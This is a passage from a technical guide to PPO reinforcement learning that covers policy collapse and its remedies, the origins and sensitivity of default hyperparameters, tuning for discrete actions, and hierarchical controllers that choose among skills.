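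The collapse also did not reverse. A dead ReLU neuron passes no gradient back, so the weights that feed it stop learning. To measure the damage, Moalla and colleagues trained saved copies of the network for a fixed time each to imitate a randomly initialised network. The remaining error, called *capacity loss*, rose sharply around the collapse. PPO's own objective also improved less and less on each rollout.

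### How collapse gets past clipping

A trust region should prevent a sudden change like this, but updates in one state can push a clipped sample in another further outside the clip range, as Wang and colleagues proved. Poor features make this interference much worse. In the network's output layer alone, an update on state $x$ changes the scores in state $y$ in proportion to the dot product of their features, $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(y)$. Most of these products are small when features point in many different directions, but if the features line up, every update moves the policy in every state.

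Moalla and colleagues worked this out for the extreme case of two states and a single live neuron. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 at corridor position $x$ and 3 at position $y$. The robot goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, and going right had a positive advantage at both positions. With a clip range of 0.2, the probability of going right should stop at 0.6. It reaches 0.6 first at $y$, where the neuron's output is larger, and the sample from $y$ then has no gradient. But the probability at $x$ is still only about 0.53, so the sample from $x$ keeps raising the score for going right at both positions. By the time the probability at $x$ reaches 0.6, the probability at $y$ is 0.77, a ratio of 1.54.

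If the neuron output −1 at $y$ instead, the updates from the two samples would conflict. Raising the probability of going right to 0.6 at $x$ would lower it to 0.4 at $y$, although going right was a good action there too.

The measurements on Atari fit this explanation. While the features remained varied, there was no clear relation between their rank and how far ratios went past the clip limit. Once the rank fell to single digits, the ratios below the lower limit became far smaller. This suggests that poor features weaken the trust region, and the resulting large policy changes damage the features further. Moalla and colleagues claim this link mainly for the period around the collapse. The slow decline leading up to the collapse starts while clipping still works about as well as usual, and they do not identify its cause.

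### Earlier signs of lost plasticity

Dohare, Lan and Mahmood described "policy collapse" in 2023. In their experiments, performance fell as training continued, even though the task stayed the same, and they traced the problem to the optimiser. In a larger study, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk while the friction of the ground changed from time to time. Standard PPO lost its ability to adapt. *Continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a few of the least-used neurons to random weights, preserved most or all of that ability when combined with a small penalty on large weights. PPO with both changes also kept improving when the friction stayed constant.

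Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) complicate this result in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the changing-friction test with 100 seeds and recorded the standard deviation of the Gaussian policy. Performance collapsed when the standard deviation collapsed, and the remedies that worked best also kept the standard deviation largest. When they forced standard PPO to follow the standard deviations from a run with a weight penalty and an adjusted optimiser, it performed about as well as that run. With the random noise in the final policies turned off, continual backpropagation received about 20% less reward than the weight penalty alone. The ant experiments may therefore reveal more about Gaussian exploration than about damaged networks, and may be less relevant to softmax policies, which have no standard deviation to shrink.

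*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) provides more direct evidence for discrete actions. Its agents collected jewels in a grid world with four moves and played CoinRun, a platform game with nine actions. Training had ten rounds, and the levels changed after each one. A network that carried on from the previous round eventually did worse than one restarted from random weights, even when the new levels came from the same distribution as the old ones. Larger weights and more dead neurons were associated with worse performance, but the size of the gradient was not significantly related to it. Juliani and Ash saw no policy collapse in longer runs on unchanging levels, so losing plasticity does not always lead to the kind of breakdown that occurred on Atari.

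### More copies of the environment

A rollout of 1,024 steps can come from eight games played for 128 steps each or from 128 games played for eight steps each. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, compared the two on ten Atari games with five seeds, and the 128 short segments gave better results. Consecutive steps of one game resemble each other, so playing many separate games covers more of the possible states. Using more, shorter segments also worked better on three simulated robot tasks, although Rudin and colleagues had found that PPO did poorly when each robot contributed fewer than 25 steps. The best split probably depends on how long rewards take to follow actions and on how good the critic is.

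Larger rollouts helped too, especially when the extra data came from more copies of the game. Doubling the number of copies fully offset the harm of raising the epochs from four to eight. As the number of copies grew, feature rank rose, fewer neurons were inactive and the weights stayed smaller. Mayor and colleagues used CleanRL with its default settings, which split each rollout into four minibatches whatever its size, so a larger rollout also means fewer gradient steps over the same total experience. This could explain part of the benefit, but not the comparison at 1,024 steps, where the number of gradient steps was equal.

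Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, studied a milder failure, in which performance levels off too early. They treat each full round of PPO as a single noisy step. If the policy moves too far based on one rollout, it jumps around a good solution without settling on it. More epochs and a wider clip range both make the step larger, and a larger rollout makes its direction more reliable.

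Their best evidence comes from restarting agents that had stopped improving at controlling 512 different simulated robot bodies. When they held the policy closer to its recent versions, learning resumed at once and reached the level of agents that had trained that way from the start, so the networks had not lost the ability to learn. Tuning the learning rate alone did not remove the plateau. A practitioner can therefore test a stalled run by loading a saved copy and continuing with a smaller clip range or larger rollouts. If returns soon rise, the steps were too large, since a collapsed network would not respond this way.

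Beukman and colleagues recommend adding copies of the environment while leaving the minibatch size and learning rate alone, so that each rollout has more minibatches. This keeps the number of gradient steps per unit of experience the same, which suggests that larger rollouts help for reasons beyond fewer updates. On Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics puzzles, the earlier default setup stopped improving before ten billion steps. With 512 times as many copies, over a million in total, performance was still rising at a trillion steps. That run used 128 graphics processors and, to save time, larger minibatches than they recommend. Their analysis covers only tasks with frequent rewards, so it may not apply to a robot that earns a reward only on delivery.

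### Penalising changes in the features

Adding copies of the environment is often impractical, and several remedies act on the network instead. *Proximal Feature Optimization* (PFO), which Moalla and colleagues proposed, extends the idea of a trust region from the action probabilities to the features. It subtracts a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big\| h_\theta(s_t) - h_{\text{old}}(s_t) \big\|^2$$

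from the objective, where $h$ is the vector of pre-activations. The penalty applies to pre-activations because a dead neuron's output is zero before and after the update and would contribute nothing.

They tested each remedy on the tasks with the worst collapses, using 15 runs per game (three epoch settings with five seeds each). With PFO, none of the runs on Phoenix or Name This Game collapsed. Feature rank was higher, fewer neurons died, and ratios exceeded the clip limits by less. The best runs also scored slightly higher than the best runs without PFO. Of all the remedies they tried, PFO had the most consistent effect on the features and the trust region, even though they had not tuned its weight. It is the best-supported remedy for this failure, though the evidence comes from a single paper.

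### Adjusting the optimiser

PPO usually uses the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. By default, the first average covers about the last 10 gradient steps and the second about the last 1,000. At 16 gradient steps per rollout, the second average covers about 60 rollouts, most of them from much older policies.

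The mismatch causes trouble when gradients suddenly grow. Suppose a gradient has been steady at 1, giving Adam's step its normal size, and then jumps to 10. Ten steps later, the first average has risen to 6.9, but the square root of the second average is only 1.4, so the step is almost five times its normal size. If both averages reached back 10 steps, the step would stay slightly below normal.

Moalla and colleagues tried matching the two averages in this way and, separately, resetting both after every rollout. On Atari, both changes raised feature rank, kept the ratios closer to the clip range and sometimes improved returns, but neither prevented collapse. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) proposes keeping the averages but restarting Adam's step counter when the data change, which makes the next few steps smaller. This improved results on Atari and on Craftax, a survival game. Adjusting Adam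 is easy enough to be worth trying, but I would not rely on it alone for a long run.

### Sharing layers between policy and critic

The policy and the critic can have separate networks or share everything except their output layers. Moalla and colleagues used separate networks in their main experiments. When they shared layers instead, the effect depended on how often the game gave rewards. On Phoenix and Name This Game, where rewards are frequent, sharing prevented the lowest feature ranks, reduced the excess in the ratios and raised returns in some cases. The critic's varied targets seem to keep the shared features useful.

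On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing a network between the policy and the critic made both the rank and performance collapse. A critic that almost always has to predict the same value can do so with little variety in its features, and a policy that shares the network is limited to those features. To test whether rare rewards were responsible, 90% of the rewards in Phoenix were hidden at random, and sharing became harmful there too. The delivery robot's rewards are also rare, so its policy and critic should have separate networks.

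In experiments by Mayor and colleagues, separate networks collapsed on Atari with the default amount of data, but doubling the number of parallel copies of the game prevented the collapse. With plenty of parallel data, separate networks did better than shared ones.

### Normalisation and pulling weights back

*Layer normalisation* rescales the values within a layer to keep their average and spread steady. In Juliani and Ash's tests, it restored the agents' ability to learn the levels they trained on, but results on unseen levels were inconsistent. When each round shuffled the parts of the image, agents with layer normalisation did worse on unseen levels than agents with no remedy.

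Combining it with a gentle pull towards random starting weights fixed both problems. After every gradient step, the program multiplies each weight by $1-\beta$ and adds $\beta$ times a freshly drawn initial weight, with $\beta = 10^{-6}$. Over a million steps, this would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 63%. Penalising distance from the original weights worked similarly. Both methods also raised scores over 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent keeps discovering new rooms.

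Remedies applied less continuously did worse. Resetting only the output layer failed in all three kinds of level change, and *plasticity injection*, which adds a fresh output layer while freezing the old one, did worse than no remedy. These experiments tested adaptation to new levels, and Moalla and colleagues did not try normalisation on their collapsing agents. Normalisation is therefore a sensible default for long training, though it has not been shown to cure collapse.

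### What to log

Average return falls too late to serve as a warning, and entropy can look healthy throughout. Most of the useful signals need only the network's outputs on a recent rollout:

- The size of the pre-activations in the policy's last hidden layer. Some growth is normal, but rapid growth tended to come before the fall in rank. The size of the features after the activation function is less reliable, because it can stay level as neurons die.
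- The policy's feature rank, kept separate from the critic's. On Atari, single digits meant trouble, though the threshold may differ for other networks and action lists.
- The share of neurons that output zero for every state in the rollout, and the overall size of the weights.
- How much each action's probability varies between states. A new policy also acts almost the same everywhere, so the warning sign is variation that has risen and then falls.
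- The average ratio among samples below the lower clip limit, and how much the objective improves on each rollout. The ratios are informative only during the decline. They return to the clip range after a collapse, because the policy has almost stopped changing.

Capacity loss takes more compute to measure because each saved network needs a separate training run. Moalla and colleagues measured it 41 times per run but logged the other signals about a thousand times. A collapsed policy does not recover, so the program should also save the network regularly. Training can then restart from before the decline, with fewer epochs or a penalty on feature changes.

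## Default settings: where they come from and how much they matter

The number of epochs is one of about ten settings that every PPO program needs, and most libraries supply a default value for each. The usual values come from two sets that OpenAI published in 2017, one for Atari games and one for simulated robots. At least one popular library now applies the robot set to every task, including those with discrete actions.

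### Two sets of values

The table shows the settings that Schulman and colleagues published, those in *baselines* (the repository with OpenAI's official code), and the Stable-Baselines3 defaults. All five columns have a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95.

| Setting | 2017 paper, Atari | Baselines, Atari | 2017 paper, robots | Baselines, robots | Stable-Baselines3, any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
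| Steps per copy in each rollout | 128 | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Minibatch size | 256 | a quarter of the rollout | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Epochs | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.00025, falling to 0 | 0.00025, falling to 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003, falling to 0 | 0.0003 |
| Clip range | 0.1, falling to 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CleanRL has no column because, according to the ICLR Blog Track guide, its developers closely matched the baselines code. The two baselines columns therefore give a fair idea of its default settings.

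The robot values come from the 2017 comparison of clipping with a KL penalty, for which Schulman and colleagues chose tasks that needed little compute. They searched over the clip range and the penalty settings but gave no reason for the other values. For harder tasks with a simulated humanoid, they changed most of the values, using 512 steps per copy, 15 epochs, minibatches of 4,096 and 32 or 128 copies.

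Stable-Baselines3 nevertheless uses the robot values whatever the action space. An older page of its documentation lists the same numbers, so they have been stable for years. The library's predecessor, Stable Baselines, used rollouts of 128 steps by default, so the longer rollout of 2,048 steps came with the newer library. Even SB3-Contrib's version of PPO with action masking, a tool for discrete tasks, defaults to 2,048 steps, 10 epochs and no entropy bonus (*Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*).

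These defaults make a discrete task train quite differently from the way OpenAI trained on Atari. With eight copies of the environment, PPO under the Atari settings collects 1,024 steps per rollout and takes 16 gradient steps on them, or one for every 64 environment steps. Under the Stable-Baselines3 defaults, it collects 16,384 steps and takes 2,560 gradient steps, or one for every 6.4. The policy therefore gets fresh data a sixteenth as often, with ten times as many gradient steps per environment step and no bonus to encourage exploration.

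People who tune for a particular task often choose settings that differ from the defaults. One configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, is for a simple discrete task. It uses eight copies of the environment running for 32 steps each, 20 epochs, a $\lambda$ of 0.8 and a learning rate that starts at 0.001.

### How much of PPO's advantage is in the code

A program contains many decisions that do not appear in any table of settings. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine that were in OpenAI's PPO code but not in the corresponding TRPO code. Two scale and clip the rewards, and two more do the same to the observations. The others are the initial weights, the tanh activation function, a falling learning rate, a clipped critic loss and a cap on the size of the gradient.

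Reward scaling is an implementation detail that departs far from the published algorithm. The program keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the sums so far. If that standard deviation is 5, a reward of 10 becomes 2. The standard deviation changes during training, so the critic has to predict returns whose scale also changes.

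To separate the effect of the implementation details from that of the algorithm, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without those details on three simulated robots. They tuned each version and trained at least 80 agents for each average. The 95% confidence intervals were all within 7% of the averages below.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
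| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with the details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" attributes most of PPO's gain over TRPO to implementation details. Their measured share depends on whether the details are added before or after the switch from TRPO's objective to PPO's. On Walker2d, PPO's total gain is 501 points. Switching to the bare PPO objective first loses 56 points, and adding the details then gains 557. If the details come first, they add 259 points and the switch adds 242. On all three robots tested, the details account for at least half of the gain in either order. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details scores higher than PPO.

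That last result slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard combination from OpenAI's code. The comparison is still strong evidence that the 2017 paper's explanation for PPO's success was incomplete, at least for robots.

The version without clipping matched PPO on Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but did clearly worse on Walker2d. In the 2017 test, by contrast, removing clipping gave an average below that of a random policy. Learning-rate tuning probably explains the difference. The 2017 test kept the rate at 0.0003, whereas the best tuned policy rates without clipping were between 0.00002 and 0.00007, five to eight times lower than the best rates with clipping. Small steps can evidently provide much of the benefit of clipping, and clipping makes a larger learning rate usable.

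The details also changed how far the policy moved. On Humanoid, both versions of PPO kept the average KL divergence below TRPO's limit of 0.07, although their largest ratios regularly went past the clip range. The divergence rose throughout training without the details, but with them it peaked about halfway and then fell, as expected with a falling learning rate. PPO's reputation for stable updates is therefore partly due to its learning rate schedule.

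None of these experiments used discrete actions. Several of the details are also implemented differently on Atari, where the code replaces each reward with its sign and divides pixel values by 255, so their effect there could be larger or smaller.

### Thirty-seven details and two very different scores

The ICLR Blog Track guide also covers Atari. It rebuilds PPO from OpenAI's code, checks the results against the original, and lists 37 implementation details: 13 that apply everywhere, nine for Atari, nine for continuous actions, five for networks with memory, and one for actions made up of several discrete choices.

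Some of the Atari details change the task itself. The program repeats each action for four frames, treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode, and presses the fire button at the start of games that wait for it. Nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI could say where the fire-button rule came from. Other details matter more than they appear to. In the guide's experiments, leaving the pixel values between 0 and 255 instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1 made the KL divergence explode at the first update.

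OpenAI revised its code several times, and the scores changed with it:

| Code | Breakout | Pong | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, 2017 | 275 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
| Baselines, October 2018 | 114 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| Baselines, January 2020 | 409 | 20.6 | 2,628 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 398 | 21.0 | 3,397 |
| CleanRL | about 402 | about 20.4 | about 2,131 |

In the 2017 paper, an older policy gradient method called A2C scored 303 on Breakout. One version of OpenAI's PPO code would lose badly to A2C and another would beat it comfortably. A reported win over "PPO" on a game like this means little unless the paper names the PPO code used.

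The guide does not identify which revision caused the jump from 114 to 409. Each score comes from one to three random seeds, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. But the more than threefold difference on Breakout is too large for random seeds to explain, and the libraries that copied the 2020 version have Breakout scores within 3% of each other. The guide uses a Breakout score of 400 as a quick test of whether a PPO program is faithful to the official one. It also reports that the KL divergence, estimated from the sampled log-probabilities, generally stays below 0.02 in a healthy run.

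OpenAI's code shares layers between the policy and the critic by default, but separate networks clearly did better in tests on simple control tasks.

### The largest ablation

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested more than 50 choices. Trying every combination was impossible, and setting every choice at random produced agents that hardly learned. So they sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network design or data collection. For each group, they drew random values for its choices and the learning rate, and held everything else at settings close to OpenAI's defaults for robot tasks, with 256 copies of the environment.

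Each configuration was trained with three seeds, and its score was the median across seeds of the average return over all of training, which favours fast learners. For each value of a choice, the study reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a practitioner could expect from that value after trying about 20 random combinations of the other choices in the group.

Beyond the results on advantages and the critic, their main findings were:

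- **Initial policy.** Making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Papers rarely mention this choice.
- **Inputs.** Normalising the observations was essential on four of the five robots.
- **Discount factor.** Performance depended heavily on it. A value of 0.99 was reasonable everywhere, but they recommend tuning it for each task.
- **Learning rate.** It had a very strong effect, and 0.0003 was safe on all five robots. Lowering it to zero over training brought only small gains, except for 15% on Ant.
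- **Rollout size.** The total number of steps per rollout mattered considerably, while the minibatch size made little difference in the range they tried.
- **Clip range.** Values of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably everywhere, but 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some robots. They suggest starting at 0.25.
- **Entropy.** Neither an entropy bonus nor any other penalty on the policy helped much, except on HalfCheetah.

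The entropy result is the most likely to mislead someone with a discrete task. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect the entropy bonus was redundant because they had already chosen a good initial spread for the policy's Gaussian noise. A softmax policy has no separate setting for its spread. It starts close to uniform and can lose nearly all its randomness within a few rounds, as the problem with 100 actions showed. So the study gives little support for using Stable-Baselines3's default entropy coefficient of 0 on discrete tasks.

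The importance of the initial policy may not carry over in the same form either, because the 66% gain was measured with a Gaussian policy on one robot.

### Measuring sensitivity

A default is only as good as its performance on tasks that nobody tuned it for. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* gives a way to measure this. For each task, it rescales returns so that the 5th percentile of all results is 0 and the 95th percentile is 1. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled score of setting $h$ on task $e$, and there are $E$ tasks, the sensitivity of an algorithm is

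$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the average score with the best setting for each task. The second is the average score of the best single setting for all of them. Suppose the delivery robot works in a short corridor and a long one, and an engineer tries three settings. With invented scores:

| Setting | Short corridor | Long corridor | Average |
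|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

Tuning separately for each corridor, with A in the short one and C in the long one, gives an average of 0.85. The best single setting, B, averages 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which the engineer loses by using one setting for both.

The experiments covered plain PPO and six versions that normalise the advantages, the critic's targets or the observations. Each version ran 200 times with each of 625 settings on each of five simulated robots, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. The settings were every combination of five values each for the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the entropy coefficient and $\lambda$.

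No version both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalisation raised the tuned score but also increased sensitivity. This contradicts a common argument that normalisation makes one setting suit many tasks.

For someone who will not tune at all, what matters is the best single setting's score, which equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity. With the usual rescaling of each minibatch, the tuned score rose by more than the sensitivity did, so the best single setting also scored higher. With the two methods that divide advantages by a range of returns, including the one from DreamerV3, sensitivity rose by more, so the best single setting scored lower. The usual rescaling therefore did fairly well in this study, although it did poorly with the navigation agents of Wijmans and colleagues.

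The study also counted how many of the four quantities an engineer must tune for each task to get 95% of the fully tuned score. For some versions, tuning three was nearly as good as tuning all four, while for others each additional quantity helped about as much as the one before it.

PPO was noticeably sensitive to its settings even though the five tasks were fairly similar, and a more varied set might show more sensitivity. All five tasks had continuous actions, so these results can't be used to estimate sensitivity on discrete tasks. The grid was coarse, with learning rates a factor of ten apart, and it did not vary the clip range, rollout length, number of epochs or discount factor.

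### The full step to the new policy

One default is so basic that no library lists it. At the end of each round, PPO adopts the weights that its gradient steps have reached, and collects the next rollout with them. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that this is a choice. If a round begins with weights $\theta_k$ and ends with $\theta_k^*$, the program could instead set

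$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sigma\,(\theta_k^* - \theta_k)$$

*Outer-PPO* multiplies the change that each round of PPO makes to the weights by a factor $\sigma$, which is 1 in ordinary PPO. If a round would move one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, $\sigma = 0.5$ moves it to 0.52 and $\sigma = 1.6$ moves it to 0.564. A value above 1 takes a larger step in a direction that PPO estimated within a modest clip range. Widening the clip range also allows larger steps, but the direction may be less reliable.

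The tests used six simulated robots and eight discrete tasks. Four of the discrete tasks came from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and four from Jumanji, a collection that includes puzzles such as 2048 and the Rubik's Cube. The comparison was unusually fair to PPO, which was tuned for 600 trials per task, each with four agents. Tuning for Outer-PPO started from the best PPO settings after 500 trials and covered only 40 values of $\sigma$. The final comparison used 64 seeds per task.

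Changing $\sigma$ improved results by 5% to 10% on the robots and the Jumanji tasks but not on MinAtar. The best value ranged from 0.5 to 2.3, depending on the task. Using a single value for a whole group of tasks did not significantly improve on $\sigma = 1$, and on MinAtar performance fell quickly as $\sigma$ rose above 1. Adding momentum from earlier rounds also improved results on the robots and Jumanji, but by less.

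The full step is a good default, though not always the best value. Outer-PPO is worth trying only after the ordinary settings are right, and only if one is willing to tune $\sigma$ for each task. Each run lasted ten million steps, so the gains might shrink in longer training.

### What to vary first on a discrete task

Tan and colleagues also published the best ordinary PPO settings from their search, which is some of the most direct evidence on tuning PPO for discrete actions:

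| Task | Steps per rollout, all copies | Epochs | Policy learning rate | Discount | $\lambda$ | Clip range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 16,384 | 3 | 0.00083 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Breakout | 1,024 | 14 | 0.00018 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Freeway | 8,192 | 10 | 0.00069 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders | 4,096 | 16 | 0.00003 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2048 | 8,192 | 9 | 0.00049 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
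| Maze | 8,192 | 7 | 0.00065 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Rubik's Cube | 16,384 | 13 | 0.00090 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Snake | 8,192 | 11 | 0.00060 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Six robots (range) | 1,024 to 16,384 | 2 to 4 | 0.00010 to 0.00063 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 0.10 to 0.34 |

Each row is the best result of a noisy search over 11 settings at once, and quite different values might have done nearly as well, so no single row is a recommendation. The spread within a column is more informative because it shows how wide a search needs to be.

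The learning rate should be tuned first. Its best value varied by a factor of 30 across the eight discrete tasks, and it was among the most influential choices in the robot studies. Lowering it also made PPO get stuck less often in the 100-action problem. A reasonable starting value is 0.00025, which is used for Atari, with a search from about 0.00003 to 0.001.

The best $\lambda$ was 0.70 or lower on seven of the eight discrete tasks, far below the default of 0.95, but 0.89 or higher on five of the six robots. The best discount factors fell within a numerically narrow range, but small differences matter because 0.90 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead and 0.99 to about 100. A controller whose actions are whole subtasks needs further changes to the discount factor and the rollout length.

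The rollout size and the number of epochs are best chosen together, because both affect how much the policy learns from each batch. The discrete tasks mostly favoured more epochs than the robot tasks did, whereas OpenAI's defaults use fewer for Atari (4) than for robots (10). This is a reason to try both values, but not to assume that more is better, because the runs were short and extra epochs make collapse happen sooner in long runs. For long training, 4 epochs is the safer starting point.

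The evidence is weakest for the entropy coefficient, because Tan and colleagues did not include it in their search and the other studies of it used robots. The theory of softmax policies supports a small positive value, and OpenAI's Atari settings use one. On a discrete task in Stable-Baselines3, I would first raise the coefficient from its default of 0 to 0.01, then try values a few times larger and smaller.

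Tuning the clip range can be left until later. Its best values on the discrete tasks lay between 0.12 and 0.30, so the usual 0.2 is unlikely to be far wrong. Adam's momentum can also stay at its usual value of 0.9, which Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend after finding that Adam works better with momentum. The exact cap on the gradient made little difference in their robot experiments.

Settings interact, so varying one at a time can miss the best combination. The best learning rate, for example, depends on the minibatch size. Trying about 20 random combinations of the important settings, with at least three seeds each, is a better use of the same computing time. The best combination then needs to be rerun with new seeds, because the best of 20 noisy results will usually look better than it is.

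## Using PPO to choose among subtasks

A high-level controller can use the same softmax policy and clipped objective as before, choosing among skills instead of single moves. But a skill such as fetching a parcel may take five steps or fifty, and standard PPO code assumes every action takes one step. This affects the rewards, the discounting and the meaning of most default settings.

### What defines a skill

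Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the standard definition in 1999, under the name *options*. An option has three parts, which *Situationally Aware Options* (2017) writes as $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- $I$ is the set of states where the skill may start.
- $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy that picks actions while the skill runs.
- $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the skill ends in state $s$.

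The delivery robot can start its "deliver" skill only while it carries a parcel, and the skill ends when the robot hands over the parcel or its battery gets too low. A single move also fits the definition, as a skill that always ends after one step.

Most systems use *call-and-return* execution, which *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes. The controller picks a skill, the skill acts until it ends, and then the controller picks again. In many PPO systems, every skill ends after a fixed number of steps. This is easy to program, but it can stop a skill before its task is done or keep it running afterwards.

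### Discounting over a whole skill

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which every action takes one step and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *semi-Markov decision process* allows actions of varying length. When the controller chooses a skill, the current state and that skill determine the odds of where the robot will end up and how long it will take. While the skill is running, the state alone is not enough to predict what the robot will do next, because it does not include which skill is running. For example, a robot in the middle of a corridor may go left or right depending on the skill.

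Suppose a skill $\omega$ starts at time $t$ and runs for $k$ steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives its action value as the expected discounted reward during the skill, plus the value of the state where it ends, discounted by $\gamma^k$. The one-step error from the section on advantages therefore becomes

$$\delta_t = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Say the robot runs a skill for ten steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last. The critic's value is 1.2 before the skill and 0.8 after it, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The reward arrives after nine steps of discounting, so it counts as $0.99^9 = 0.914$. The next value counts as $0.99^{10} \times 0.8 = 0.724$. The error is

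$$0.914 + 0.724 - 1.2 = 0.437$$

Unmodified PPO code treats the skill as a single step and computes $1 + 0.99 \times 0.8 - 1.2 = 0.592$, which is about a third too high.

The advantage formula needs the same change. Working backwards from the end of the rollout, the program adds $\gamma^k \lambda$ times the next decision's advantage to each error, instead of $\gamma\lambda$ times. Standard code applies the same discount to every transition, so the rollout must also store each skill's length, $k$. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction for the critic's targets in a system where every skill lasts ten steps.

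When all skills have the same length, leaving out the correction does little harm. The controller still solves a consistent problem, but with a longer horizon than the programmer intended. For 10-step skills, setting the discount factor to $0.99^{10} = 0.904$ mostly fixes this. When skills differ in length, the controller can learn the wrong preference. Suppose the robot can deliver its last parcel by a direct route in 5 steps or by a detour in 40, and receives a reward of 1 on delivery. The correct returns are 0.96 and 0.68. Unmodified code counts each route as one decision with a reward of 1, so training does not favour the direct route.

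### What the default settings now mean

Most PPO settings count actions, and an action is now a whole skill. The table shows what the Stable-Baselines3 defaults amount to when each skill lasts ten steps and the program counts environment steps in its rollout:

| Quantity | Single moves | Ten-step skills |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in a rollout of 2,048 environment steps | 2,048 | about 205 |
| Gradient steps per rollout (minibatches of 64, 10 epochs) | 320 | 40 |
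| How far a discount of 0.99 per choice looks ahead | about 100 steps | about 1,000 steps |
| Choices in an episode of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100 |

With only 205 decisions per rollout, the controller's gradient is much noisier than that of a flat policy, which has no hierarchy. The last minibatch in each epoch would hold just 13 decisions, too few to estimate the average advantage reliably. To collect 2,048 decisions, the robot needs 20,480 environment steps, which could come from ten copies of the environment.

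Many programs instead run the whole skill within one call to the environment. The library then counts each decision as one step, so the same setting collects 2,048 decisions and uses 20,480 environment steps. The total training budget also grows tenfold, even though the number in the configuration file stays the same. Comparisons with a flat policy should therefore measure training in environment steps for both policies.

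A discount of 0.99 per ten-step decision is nearly the same as 0.999 per environment step. The task may need this longer horizon, but it is important to choose it deliberately.

Hierarchy helps PPO assign credit over longer delays. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error 100 environment steps later has a weight of only 0.002 in a flat policy's advantage estimate. For a controller whose skills each last ten steps, the same delay is ten decisions, and the weight is about $(0.904 \times 0.95)^{10} = 0.22$. A distant reward can therefore affect the update for the decision that caused it without many rounds of critic training first.

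A rollout can also end while a skill is still running. The value of the last state is then the value of making a fresh choice there, which may differ from the value of continuing the skill. The safest solution is to keep the unfinished decision until its skill ends and train on it with the next rollout. Its stored probability then comes from a slightly older policy, but this affects only one decision per copy of the environment.

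### A controller over fixed skills

In the simplest design, the programmer trains the skills first, freezes them, and then uses PPO to train only the controller. The skills are then part of the controller's environment, and each choice keeps the same meaning throughout training. PPO needs no changes except the discount correction.

*Neuroevolution Is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated half cheetah that had to jump over hurdles. Eight methods first produced sets of skills on flat ground. Four of the methods reward skills for being easy to tell apart, and the other four evolve large collections of varied behaviours. For each set, a PPO controller then picked one skill at a time and ran it for ten steps. The controller trained for 200 million environment steps, or 20 million decisions.

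Only two of the eight methods, one of each kind, produced skills with which the controller learned to clear several hurdles in a row. All the controllers used PPO and had the same amount of experience, so the difference came from the skills. The successful sets presumably contained movements that could combine into a jump. More PPO training cannot help if no sequence of the available skills gets the robot over a hurdle.

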